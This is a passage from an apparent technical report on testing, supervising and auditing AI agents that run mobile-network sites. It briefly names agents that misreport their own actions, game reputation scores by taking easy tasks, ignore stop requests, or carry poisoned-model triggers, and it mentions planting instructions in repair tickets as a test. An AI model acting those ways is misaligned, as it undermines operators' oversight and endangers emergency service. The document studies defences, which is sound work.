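In the third stage, testers give the agent bad information. For the stadium agent, they might freeze the load figures for ten minutes, delete the match schedule, make two sensors disagree, or hide an instruction in a repair ticket. They should also make tools fail, including cases where a tool returns "success" but nothing has changed.

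Tickets need particular attention because customers are often wrong about the cause of their problem. A spectator with a broken phone may report that the whole stadium has no signal. The benchmark *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests troubleshooting agents with unreliable user tickets.

People tend to write tests for the failures they can imagine. Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, told TelecomTV that AI systems can test very unlikely scenarios that a human tester might dismiss. He was talking about finding software vulnerabilities, but operators could use the same method to generate unusual inputs for an agent. The model that writes the tests should differ from the agent's model, or the tests may miss the same problems the agent does.

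Testers should mix faulty cases with normal ones. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing to do anything, and that agent would be useless during a match.

In a joint trial by two rival operators, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, an AI agent drafts access rules from contracts. The team used several language models, including ones from Anthropic and Mistral, partly to compare how they interpret complex texts. Biometric Update lists four safeguards that apply before a rule goes live: a dry run, human approval of high-risk changes, a controlled rollout, and negative testing with conflicting or incomplete data.

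The dry run, approval and rollout check each rule the agent writes, while negative testing checks the agent itself. Checking each output works here because an access rule can wait a day for approval. It would not work for an agent that changes radio settings every few seconds, so operators would have to rely much more on what they learned about the agent beforehand. Without published pass marks or error rates, the trial is stronger evidence that such a procedure is practical than that it is sufficient.

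### Running beside staff, then at live sites

Next, the agent receives live data from the stadium but has permission only to read. Its proposals go into a log that the duty engineers cannot see until they have made their own decisions, because otherwise they may simply follow the agent. Reviewers then compare the agent's proposals with the engineers' decisions without knowing which are the agent's. A disagreement doesn't always count against the agent, since the engineer may have been wrong.

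This stage gives the first realistic timings if the agent runs on the site's own hardware. It also shows how the agent handles uncleaned data. It can't show the effects of the agent's actions, because no one carries them out. The agent may propose closing a cell every evening, for example, and this stage wouldn't reveal any harm the closure would cause. The period also has to include some matches, because a quiet month would test very little.

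The first live sites should be places where cells overlap, engineers can arrive quickly and a mistake would affect few people. They should also differ from one another, or the results will apply to only one kind of site. NVIDIA recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk areas, so that people review proposals before any change to the live network. An operator could have a person approve every change at these sites at first, and later stop requiring approval for low-risk changes.

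For the wider release, the operator might add groups of 10, 100 and then 1,000 sites, pausing after each. Neighbouring sites should be in different groups so that, if a release is faulty, nearby cells still running without it can take some of the load while engineers restore the old version.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the operator needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

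**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p**

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once during the test, the same claim needs about 4,740 trials.

If agents across the network take 100,000 actions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 100 failures daily. This may be acceptable if each failure moves a few phones to a slightly worse cell, but not if each one interrupts an ambulance's video. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a day on average, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

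Repeated attempts weaken the claim. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If its vendor submits ten slightly different versions that are equally unreliable, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The operator should therefore record every attempt and ask vendors how many earlier versions failed. The test would also reject even a good agent, one that fails only once in 10,000 actions, about a quarter of the time, so the operator might plan a longer test that tolerates a few harmless failures.

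The calculation's weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. They all use the same model, instructions and maps. If the model mistakes a failing cable for a crowd surge in one trial, it will probably do so again whenever the alarms look similar. Running one case 3,000 times mainly tests whether the model answers consistently.

Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in similar groups. If each group contains *m* trials and ρ measures how alike their results are, then:

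**equivalent independent trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 30 simulated matches with 100 decisions each, and the agent never fails.

| Likeness within a match (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate the test can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | Above 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | Above 4.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 30 | Above 9.5% |

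Nobody knows the right value of ρ for a network agent in advance, and when failures are rare, the correction is only a guide. Still, it shows why 300 matches with ten decisions each would be much better evidence than 30 matches with 100 each. Varying the weather, the crowd, which equipment is broken and the other agents helps more than adding repetitions.

Live trials gather evidence slowly. If each site takes ten actions a day, five trial sites need 60 days to reach 3,000 actions. If each site also loses its link to the control centre once a year on average, there is a 44% chance that none of the five will lose its link in those 60 days. Engineers therefore have to disconnect the cable on purpose during the trial rather than wait for an outage.

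### When a change cancels the approval

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. NGMN says operators need lifecycle assurance, meaning checks that continue after launch. The table gives a cautious rule for which changes to an agent require a new approval.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed model | Any decision may differ | Every stage |
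| New tool | The agent can reach its goal in new ways | Every stage that involves tools, with old and new tools together |
| New instructions or tool descriptions | The model may read its task differently | Stages 1 to 4, then a few live sites |
| New lessons in memory | Past experience now affects decisions | Stages 1 to 3, before the agent uses the lessons |
| New site or neighbouring agent | Coverage, data and conflicts differ | Stages 2 to 4 for that site |

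A new tool can add risk even if it only reads data. Suppose the load agent can already change settings, and somebody adds a tool for reading repair tickets so that the agent can explain its decisions. Anyone who can write a ticket then has a way to influence the settings.

Continued learning is the hardest case, because the agent changes without anyone installing an update. NVIDIA describes platforms that turn successful plans and records of past actions into new skills, so the agent can routinely handle problems that once needed research. An agent that adopted such skills every night would differ slightly each day from the approved version. The operator can instead collect the lessons, have engineers review them, and release them together as a new version. The agent will adapt more slowly, but the operator will know which version it tested.

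If the operator rents a model over the internet, the contract should fix the model version. The operator should also run a small set of recorded cases every day, because a sudden change in the answers may mean the provider has updated the model without notice.

An urgent security fix can't wait for 60 days of live trials. The operator can install it immediately and restrict the agent to proposing changes until the agent has passed the tests again.

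### What TM Forum certifies

A certificate could in principle save each operator from repeating this work. In October 2026, TM Forum announced its Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which it developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The software company ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding telecom companies support the certification.

The certification covers what TM Forum calls the four Ps: policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators must provide evidence of how they carry out these controls and how well the controls work. The scheme also defines trust levels. TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that the scheme is meant to measure maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability.

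Those are mostly qualities of an organisation. TelecomTV also describes the scheme as a certification process for AI systems, so parts of it may cover particular systems, but the published descriptions don't mention testing one agent at one site. A certified operator could still install a load agent that fails at the stadium. The certificate would be better evidence that the operator has someone responsible for the failure and a procedure for handling it than that the agent works.

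TelecomTV's reports don't say who will examine the evidence. Accenture also advises telecom companies, so a buyer should ask whether the same firm may prepare an operator for the assessment and then carry it out. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* says the multi-year collaboration "will result in" the certification. A buyer should therefore ask any operator that already claims to hold it for the certificate, its scope and its date.

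TM Forum has two other schemes that a vendor might mention in the same sales meeting.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who assesses it | What it says about one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI Governance Certification | Policies, people, processes and platform controls | Not stated in TelecomTV's reports | Little |
| Autonomy level validation | How far one job runs without people | Independent auditors; in China, also a government research institute | Something about ability, little about safety |
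| MODaaS certification | How a company runs its AI models | Not yet settled | Unknown until TM Forum publishes the criteria |

Autonomy level validation is the most established of the three. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* describes it as an independent audit of operators' evaluation data, and names the Danish company TDC Net, working with Ericsson, as the first to gain Level 4 for saving energy in the RAN. TelecomTV reports that Level 4 certifications rose from 15 to 53 in about a year. In China, the research institute CAICT will also test live networks under an agreement TM Forum (2026) announced in March. Live tests are stronger evidence than documents, but they measure performance against the autonomy levels, and Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that "you can be at Level 4 autonomy, but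 not trusted."

The MODaaS scheme concerns "Model-as-a-Service", in which a company offers AI models as a managed service, either internally or to customers. TM Forum (2026) announced in July that Mauritius Telecom would help define the scheme's controls and criteria. The announcement labels this work GB1087, but other TM Forum pages use that number for the guidebook on agent security. A contract that cites GB1087 should also give the title and version.

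### The gap between confidence and evidence

TM Forum's case for certification rests largely on a survey in which 72% of communication providers believed their AI was trustworthy but only 14% could produce evidence. TM Forum (2026) and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 130 AI decision-makers at 130 operators, so the percentages correspond to about 94 and 18 operators. If the sample were random, the true share with evidence would probably lie between 8% and 20%.

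The 14% figure is stricter than the headline suggests. Mark Newman explains in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that it counts operators with evidence that outsiders can review. An operator with good internal test records that it cannot share would presumably not count. One person answered for each company and may not have known about every test. TM Forum also has an interest in the result, since it now offers a certification to close the gap. Even so, respondents had more reason to exaggerate their evidence than to hide it, so the low figure is fairly believable.

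Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, reports that the survey found operators' governance of AI roughly keeping pace with deployment, although the researchers had expected it to lag. Most operators have rules for AI but lack proof that their systems follow them. Enthusiasm from boards may not help. One operator's chief AI officer told TM Forum that boards seemed willing to accept any risk for a press release about AI.

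TM Forum tested controls for AI agents at a hackathon in Dallas in October, where more than 200 developers in 40 teams worked in a simulated telecom environment. The winning team, from the IT company Infosys, built a system that stopped autonomous operations when they broke preset limits and passed the decision to a person. It also monitored spending and drift, a gradual change in performance. Participants created 196 agents and made more than 35,000 model calls under these kinds of controls. TelecomTV doesn't report how many of those calls went wrong, so its figures don't show a failure rate.

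### Earned autonomy and reputation scores

Some operators will want to give an agent more freedom as it builds up a good record, and there is a strong case for this. No digital twin or recorded case fully reproduces a live network, and an agent with narrow powers can make its first mistakes where they do little damage. Companies treat new engineers in much the same way. This approach also fits Lupo's view that more autonomy requires more operational evidence, since an agent can produce that evidence only while at work. A reputation score would turn the record into a number that other agents and access systems could use.

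However, most of the record comes from routine work. Suppose the load agent makes 100,000 changes without a failure, and 20 of them involve emergency video. If the changes were independent, the overall record would support a failure rate below about 1 in 33,000. But the 20 clean changes could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 14% for emergency video. A reputation score based on the overall average could hide failures in emergency video, just as an overall call success rate can hide failed emergency calls.

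Scores can mislead in other ways. An agent that accepts only easy tasks will earn a better score than one that takes difficult repairs. A poisoned model may behave normally until its trigger appears. A run of successes can also lead an operator to relax its checks, as Rogers did just before its national outage.

Operators can keep most of the benefit by recording results separately for each type of action and each set of conditions. A thousand good decisions about idle broadband cells could then earn the agent more freedom with those cells, but no extra power over emergency video. No score should remove a fixed limit. Some events, such as losing two masts during a match, are too rare to appear in any record. For these, the operator should base the agent's powers on drills, however good its score.

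## Making failure safe

Testing makes failures rarer, but some agents will still fail at live sites. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what each site should do when its agent crashes, misbehaves or loses contact with its supervisors. Many machines should stop, since a factory robot that isn't moving is unlikely to hurt anyone, but stopping a mobile network would prevent it from carrying emergency calls.

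### How AT&T's protection became an outage

On 22 February 2024, the American operator AT&T had a nationwide outage that involved no AI agent. At 2:42 in the morning, an employee added a wrongly configured piece of equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. The error spread to other equipment, and three minutes later an automatic "protect mode" disconnected every device in the country from AT&T's voice and 5G data services to contain it.

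The outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected more than 125 million devices, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres. Police, fire and ambulance crews on FirstNet, the national network for first responders, lost service too.

The protect mode shielded other systems as intended, but it had only one response, which was very large. The FCC found that a suitable control on the equipment next to the faulty element would have prevented the outage. An operator should be able to withdraw one agent's power over one setting at one site. If the operator's only protection is to stop every agent everywhere, a small fault can cause a national outage.

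Government emergency alerts still reached AT&T's customers that morning, because they travelled through 4G equipment that stayed in service.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

A **fail-safe** system responds to a fault by moving to a state where it can do no harm. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A **fail-operational** system keeps doing its job after a fault, usually with a spare, as an airliner's flight controls do. **Graceful degradation** means giving up less important work to protect the most important. A crowded mobile cell might reduce video quality so that everyone can still make calls.

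An agent can usually be fail-safe, meaning it stops acting when something goes wrong. The network should be fail-operational for emergency calls, meaning they keep working, and degrade gracefully for everything else. This works only if the network can run without the agent, and a site can gradually lose that ability. After an agent has adjusted hundreds of settings over a year, the old fixed rules may no longer suit the site, and the engineers who understood them may have left. The operator should therefore disconnect the agent on a busy evening several times a year and make test calls.

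### When a silent mast is safer

Switching off is occasionally the right response to a failure. During the Rogers outage in Canada in July 2022, the radio masts kept transmitting although the core network had failed. Xona Partners found that many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another network for emergency calls. According to Cartt.ca's *Rogers couldn't restore 911 services any quicker during outage*, Rogers considered shutting down its radio network because phones would then "automatically connect to the strongest signal available, even from another carrier". Global News' *Rogers unable to switch customers during outage* (2022) reports that Rogers was unable to shut it down.

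AT&T's customers had a similar problem. A phone in SOS mode has no normal service but can usually still make emergency calls. During the outage, those calls failed if the phone was using an AT&T mast but could succeed if it had found another company's.

An edge site therefore needs to detect which connection it has lost. If it has lost only its link to the supervisor, it should keep carrying calls. If it can no longer complete emergency calls, it should stop transmitting after a short delay, provided another network covers the area. The base station needs its own timer for this, because the control centre may be unable to send the command. The operator should check beforehand that the other network doesn't use the same cable.

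### Safe states for three agents

The right safe state depends on what the agent does. The table gives a starting point for three agents around the stadium, including a security agent that isolates devices and equipment it flags as possible sources of an attack.

| Agent | What the site should do if the agent fails | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Saves energy | Wake all sleeping cells, a few at a time, and let no more go to sleep | A cell stays asleep because only the failed agent could wake it |
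| Steers traffic | Hold the current settings briefly, then return in small steps to the ordinary handover rules | Settings for a full stadium remain after the crowd has left |
| Isolates suspected attackers | Add no new blocks, and keep the existing ones until a person reviews them | An attacker escapes by crashing the agent |

**The energy agent** is the easiest case, since waking cells normally only uses more electricity. During a power cut, however, waking them could shorten emergency service. Suppose a site's battery holds 8 kilowatt-hours and each of its four cells draws 1 kilowatt. The battery lasts two hours with all four cells awake and eight hours with one cell covering the whole area. The safe state during a power cut is therefore one working cell, with the others asleep.

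The traffic agent has no settings that are always safe to return to. Its last settings suited the crowd when it failed, but they become less suitable as people move. Undoing them all at once could also push thousands of phones into a neighbouring cell. If the agent had shifted a handover offset by 6 dB, the ordinary controller might move it back by 1 dB a minute. The controller should go faster only if the agent's changes caused the problem.

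**The security agent** is the hardest to make safe when it fails, because both lifting and keeping its blocks can hurt people. If every block ended when the agent failed, an attacker would have a reason to crash it. If every block stayed, a false alarm could keep a healthy radio unit out of service for the rest of the match. The operator can reduce both risks by limiting what a block does. A suspicious phone can lose its data connection but still make emergency calls, and a suspicious radio unit can lose access to management systems but keep carrying traffic. If a unit provides an area's last emergency coverage, a person should decide whether to disconnect it.

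### From fault to handover

A faulty agent cannot be trusted to shut itself down properly. Ordinary code outside the agent should therefore carry out the procedure:

1. Detect the fault.
2. Refuse new commands from the agent.
3. Finish or reverse any half-done work.
4. Return control to a controller with fixed rules, or to the last configuration known to work.
5. Save the records.
6. Hand the site over to staff.

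**Detection** usually starts with a heartbeat, a short message that the agent sends every second or so. If three in a row are missing, the code assumes that the agent has failed. A heartbeat won't reveal an agent that runs normally but makes terrible decisions, so the site also needs measurements that the agent doesn't control, such as regular test calls from a phone in the stadium. The operator can then check whether the whole procedure is fast enough:

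**time to detect + time to stop the agent + time to restore service < time until someone is harmed**

If detection takes 3 seconds, stopping the agent takes 1 second and restoring the settings takes 20 seconds, recovery takes 24 seconds in total. That is fine for an energy agent but may be too long for an ambulance crew's video, which is another reason to reserve capacity for the video where the agent can't change it.

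An agent should order the steps of each plan so that the plan is safe to abandon after any of them, which also makes half-done work easier to repair. Suppose the load agent is moving the capacity reserved for emergency video from cell 112 to cell 114. It should reserve capacity in 114 before releasing it in 112. A crash between the two steps then leaves capacity reserved in both cells, which is wasteful but harmless. In the reverse order, a crash would leave the video with no reserved capacity in either cell.

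The agent should also write each step and the old setting to a journal before it acts, so that recovery code can undo the steps in reverse order. The code should restore an old value only if the current value is still the one the agent set, because an engineer or another agent may have changed it. Some steps are better finished than reversed. For example, if most of a cell's users have already moved, moving them all back would disturb them twice.

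**Rollback**, the return to an earlier configuration, can be automatic. Some routers restore their old settings unless an engineer confirms a change within a set time. Rogers had not turned this feature on, though Xona Partners found it unclear whether this would have helped with the routers that started the outage. An operator can apply the same rule to changes made by agents, but the confirmation should come from an independent test call or measurement, because an agent that made a bad change may well confirm it.

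Rollback is harder when several changes happen close together. Rogers had made more than one change that night, and its engineers first suspected the wrong one. Agents can make dozens of changes an hour, so finding the one that caused the problem may take too long. Restoring a complete configuration from before the problem is often quicker, as long as that configuration doesn't undo a security fix or rely on a mast that has since failed.

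Telecom engineers are already familiar with all of this. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC reminded operators to document how they would back out of a change and to test before and after making it. It judged that established practices of this kind, most of which had existed for about a decade, could probably have prevented or reduced AT&T's outage.

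### Bringing users back gradually

Removing the fault doesn't immediately restore the service. AT&T reversed its change in about two hours, but then every disconnected phone tried to register at once. This overloaded the registration systems, and AT&T needed more than ten further hours to clear the congestion and related problems. Some emergency calls still failed that afternoon.

A smaller version could happen at the stadium. Suppose a local core network can register 500 phones a second and 60,000 phones lose service. If the phones reconnect in turn, all of them can register in two minutes. If each phone tries every ten seconds, the network receives 6,000 requests a second, 12 times what it can handle. Many attempts will fail, and those phones will try again.

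Rogers handled phone registration better by limiting how quickly phones could register, a lesson from its April 2021 outage. Xona Partners found that service returned more smoothly as a result. An agent's fallback plan needs the same kind of limit, especially if the plan wakes many cells or restarts network functions.

The plan should also set the order of recovery. AT&T restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5:00, hours before ordinary customers had normal service. Rogers told the Canadian regulator in its *Response to RFIs* (2022) that it restored mobile service first because most people now use mobile phones to call for help. At the stadium, emergency calls and ambulance video should come back before spectators' data.

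### Keeping a way in for staff

Rogers's engineers had trouble repairing the network because they needed it to do their work. The management network, which they used to reach equipment remotely, depended on the core network that had failed. Many staff also relied on Rogers for phone and home internet service, so they couldn't easily talk to one another.

Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. About five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending other companies' SIM cards to remote sites so that its staff could communicate. Without the failed routers' error logs, the engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Early that morning, the chief technology officer had warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks.

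Rogers later built a separate management network and gave its response teams backup connections. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) records that Rogers confirmed it had carried out all the recommended measures.

An edge site needs a backup connection for remote access that doesn't share the main link's cable, power supply or login server. This could be a satellite connection or a SIM card from another operator. Engineers should also be able to work without AI. If they normally ask a cloud-based assistant to explain alarms, an outage may cut them off from it when they need it most. They should keep local manuals, a printed contact list and basic diagnostic tools, and use them in drills.

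The recovery code should copy the agent's journal and memory before anyone restarts the server, since a restart may erase them. It should then give the duty engineer a short handover note listing the site's current state, the agent's last changes, any unfinished work and any pending automatic actions. If the engineer doesn't know about the pending actions, they might open a cell by hand just before a timer closes it.

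### What NGMN's kill switch leaves open

NGMN wants operators to have kill switches for agents. Staff could use one manually, or software could trigger it when an agent crosses a red line, such as poor network performance, runaway behaviour or a security breach. The system must shut down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs. For high-risk agents, this fits the AI Act's requirement for a halt in a safe state.

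NGMN's text is a statement of what operators need, and it leaves three practical matters undefined.

It does not specify who may use the switch. If only a senior manager can use it, nobody may be available during a match. If too many people can, an attacker may steal access and stop the agent at a bad moment. A reasonable rule would let any duty engineer stop an agent, but require two people and an explanation of what went wrong to restart it. At a shared stadium, the contracts should also name who can ask for a stop on behalf of the other operator, the tower company and the venue.

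It sets no time limit. A stop can be both fast and orderly if it happens in two steps. The controller can refuse the agent's new commands within a second, and the recovery code can then spend several minutes on the unfinished work. The operator should measure both times at a real site. It should also put the part of the switch that refuses commands in the controller, since a runaway agent could ignore a request to stop.

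Stopping an agent does not stop **tasks it has already delegated**. If the load agent has asked the energy agent to keep cell 114 awake and a rival operator's agent to take 200 users for ten minutes, both tasks continue after the load agent is stopped. A2A includes a request to cancel a task, but the receiving agent can reply that the task can no longer be cancelled.

Each delegated task should therefore carry an expiry time and instructions for what to do if the agent that requested it disappears. For cell 114, the instructions would be to stay awake until the match ends. For the rival operator, they would be to keep the 200 users for the agreed ten minutes and accept no extension. The operator also needs a list of every task that traces back to the stopped agent, including those that other agents passed on.

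### When a site loses its supervisor

Suppose a digger cuts the stadium's management link while its connection to the core network survives. Calls continue and the load agent keeps running, but the control centre can no longer monitor it or use the kill switch. The agent's authority should therefore expire automatically unless the supervisor keeps renewing it. The short-lived permissions that agents receive for single tasks work the same way, but this expiry would cover everything the agent does.

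If authority lasts 60 seconds and the agent acts once a second, it can take up to 60 actions after the link fails:

**maximum unsupervised actions = actions per second × lifetime of the authority in seconds**

A shorter lifetime reduces this number but makes the agent stop during brief faults. The table assumes that the supervisor renews the authority each time a third of its lifetime has passed, and immediately after the link returns. In a hypothetical month, the link fails 30 times for 6 seconds, four times for 30 seconds and once for 10 minutes.

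| Authority lasts | Maximum unsupervised actions | Faults that stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 35 |
| 15 seconds | 15 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 1 |
| 300 seconds | 300 | 1 |

With this link, extending the lifetime from 15 to 60 seconds avoids four interruptions a month. Extending it from 60 to 300 seconds avoids no more interruptions and allows 240 more unsupervised actions. The operator should choose the shortest lifetime that covers the common faults in its own link records. It may also want different lifetimes for different powers. Authority to put cells to sleep could last 15 seconds, because a delay in saving energy does little harm.

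The figure of 60 actions assumes that the agent keeps its usual pace. A runaway agent that sends 50 commands a second could send 3,000 in the same minute. The controller should therefore also count actions and end the agent's authority after 60, even if time remains. It should measure the authority's lifetime with its own timer, because otherwise someone could extend the authority by tampering with the site's clock.

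When the authority runs out, the site enters the safe state for each agent. The ordinary controller can still take a few actions the operator approved beforehand, such as waking a cell or restoring the priority of emergency video. The agent may keep reading data and advise an engineer on site. These limits reduce the benefit of local intelligence during a long outage, when it might help most.

An attacker might cut the link to force the site into its fallback, so the fallback should keep all the security checks, even if it performs less well.

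A failure at the control centre is harder to handle than a cut cable, because 10,000 sites could lose their authority within the same minute. If they all changed their settings together, the fallback could disturb the network. Spreading the less urgent changes over ten minutes would reduce the rate to about 17 sites a second. The sites should also return to normal in stages. Before an agent resumes, its site should discard any old commands in the queue, send its records to the centre and check that its settings match what the centre expects.

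### What functional safety standards offer

Engineers in chemical plants, railways and factories have planned for dangerous failures for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard, sets out much of their method, known as functional safety. They identify a hazard, define a safety function that prevents it, and decide how reliable that function must be and how quickly it must act.

The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

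An agent that acts once a second takes 360 million actions in 100,000 hours. An operator would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years at one site, to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the agent meets even the lowest level. Testing at many sites would shorten this only if their failures were independent. It is far more practical to put the safety function in a small piece of ordinary code, such as the rule that protects an area's last emergency cell, and let the agent act within the limits that code enforces.

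IEC 61508 doesn't carry over directly to an agent. Its software methods rely on checking a program against a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of a language model's behaviour. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. The standard's methods suit equipment with clear boundaries and controlled changes, but a mobile network constantly gains new phones, software and neighbouring agents. Most of its reliability figures concern accidental faults rather than faults an attacker causes at a chosen time and place.

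ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, addresses part of this problem. It classifies systems by the part AI plays in safety. AI may carry out a safety function, influence one indirectly, or be separated so well that it cannot affect one. An operator should aim for the last arrangement. If the load agent can reduce the capacity for emergency calls, it affects safety even if its official job is optimisation. Reserving that capacity separately, as suggested for the AI Act, avoids this. TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements.

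In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety, plan for the AI to fail, and make sure the process can continue without it. They are very doubtful about letting language models make safety decisions.

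An operator can adopt most of this advice, though it is voluntary and the agencies wrote it mainly for industrial plants. The biggest difference is the manual fallback. If the AI at a waterworks fails, a trained worker may be able to open a valve by hand, but nobody can steer 60,000 phones between cells that way. The stadium's fallback therefore has to be another program with fixed rules. Engineers have to maintain and test this fallback program for as long as the agent is in service, even if the fallback rarely runs.

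## Recording and auditing what agents did

Suppose an ambulance crew at the stadium loses its video at 19:10, eight minutes after the energy agent woke cell 114. The two events may be unrelated. To find out, an auditor needs to know which agent acted, for whom and under which permission. They also need to know what information and model version the agent used, what changed in the network, and who could have stopped it. An ordinary equipment log would probably show only that the cell woke at 19:02.

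Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV that logs are not necessarily enough, because operators must be able to reconstruct a decision and show what happened. Operators need to plan for this, because they cannot recover an input that the system never saved.

### A record of one action

The log in Sharma's Guard Rail Validation, which proposes graded checks before each action, is a good starting point. For every decision, the checking program records the agent's identity, the proposed action, the risk scores, the validators' answers, any conflict, and the outcome with a reason. It also logs changes to its own policy, so an auditor can see whether somebody lowered a threshold shortly before an incident.

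Those fields show why the program allowed an action, but little about why the agent proposed it. The table adds that information, using invented values for cell 114. The cell carries emergency service, so waking it scores 1 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 11, which requires one validator.

| Auditor's question | Example entry | In Sharma's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Energy agent, stadium 3 | Yes |
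| For whom? | Duty engineer 27, through the load agent | No |
| Under which permission? | Token 8f31: wake cell 114, until 19:05 | No |
| On what information? | Loads of cells 112 and 113 at 19:01:58, and a fingerprint of the full input | No |
| With which model version? | Signed package 4.2, covering the model, instructions and tool descriptions | No |
| How did the program check it? | Score 11; one validator agreed; no conflict | Yes |
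| What changed? | Cell 114 from asleep to awake at 19:02:14; base station measurements confirmed it at 19:02:41 | Only the decision's outcome |
| Who could have stopped it? | Duty engineer 27, by kill switch; management link working | No |

The controller should write this record, because a faulty or compromised agent could misreport its own actions. The operator should also log what agents read, because if subscribers' locations leak, the auditor will need to know which agents looked them up. Sharma's paper is unclear on whether reads should be logged, because one passage excludes read-only operations from the procedure but another has the program log every low-risk decision.

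The last row of the table is easy to fill in badly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state that person's authority, what should trigger an intervention, and how to escalate a problem. The record should also show whether the engineer received a warning and had time to respond. If the agent acted within 200 ms, too fast for anyone to stop it, the record should not imply that the engineer on duty could have.

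*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share work, logs usually capture inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. At the stadium, the load agent's request and the energy agent's command would be in separate records, and the auditor would need the shared transaction number, "match 412", to connect them.

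### Protecting records at an exposed site

Anyone who breaks into the equipment room may want to change the records as well as the agent. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, like the ones that attestation compares for software. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

**hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)**

*H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Altering record 50 changes its hash and every later one. Deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

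An intruder who controls the server could still alter record 50 and recalculate all the hashes after it. The site should therefore send its latest hash, signed by its security chip, to the control centre every minute. The centre keeps these signed hashes where nobody at the site can change them. The intruder can then rewrite only the records made since the last hash was sent, which is up to 60 records if the agent acts once a second. At about 100 bytes each, a day's signed hashes total about 144 kB, so even a slow backup link can carry them.

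A cut cable widens this gap, because an intruder could alter everything recorded since the link failed. The site can send its digests over its backup connection or store copies at neighbouring sites. If digests stop arriving, the centre should treat that as a possible attack. The core network also keeps its own records, which an auditor can compare with the site's.

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed a record since the controller wrote it, but not that the record was true. If a compromised sensor sent the controller false measurements, the chain would still verify.

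Auditors also need clocks that agree. If the load agent's clock runs two seconds ahead of the energy agent's, the answer to a request may appear to come before the request. Many base stations already need very precise time for their radio work, and the edge server can often use the same source. Clocks still drift, and someone can jam or imitate satellite time signals. The site should therefore record its estimated clock error. An auditor can be sure of the order of two events from their timestamps only if:

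**difference between the timestamps > clock error at site A + clock error at site B**

When the difference is smaller, sequence numbers and references to earlier requests can often establish the order instead.

### How much to keep

Suppose the agents in a network take 100,000 actions a day. A record like the one above might be 2 kB. A full trace, with everything the model read and wrote and every tool response, might be 200 kB.

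| What the operator keeps | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Short records only | 200 MB | About 37 GB |
| A full trace of every action | 20 GB | About 3.7 TB |

A national operator can afford to store either amount. But an agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day, so it nearly reaches these volumes alone. Ten thousand such agents would produce about 1.7 TB of records and 173 TB of traces a day.

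A reasonable compromise is to keep all the short records and delete most traces after 30 days. At 20 GB a day, recent traces would take up about 600 GB. The operator needs the delay because it may discover a week later that an action that looked routine caused an outage. When the operator learns of an incident, it should suspend deletion for the sites involved.

After 30 days, the operator could keep the traces of actions that affected emergency service, actions that a check blocked or an engineer reversed, and anything connected with an incident. It should also keep a random sample of the rest, because otherwise auditors would see only decisions that somebody had already found suspicious. If the traces it kept made up 5% of the total, they would add 1 GB a day.

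Each short record can contain the hash of its trace, so the operator can delete the trace without breaking the chain. If the trace contains something easy to guess, such as a phone number, the system should add a random value before calculating the hash and delete that value along with the trace. Otherwise, somebody could hash every possible phone number and find the match.

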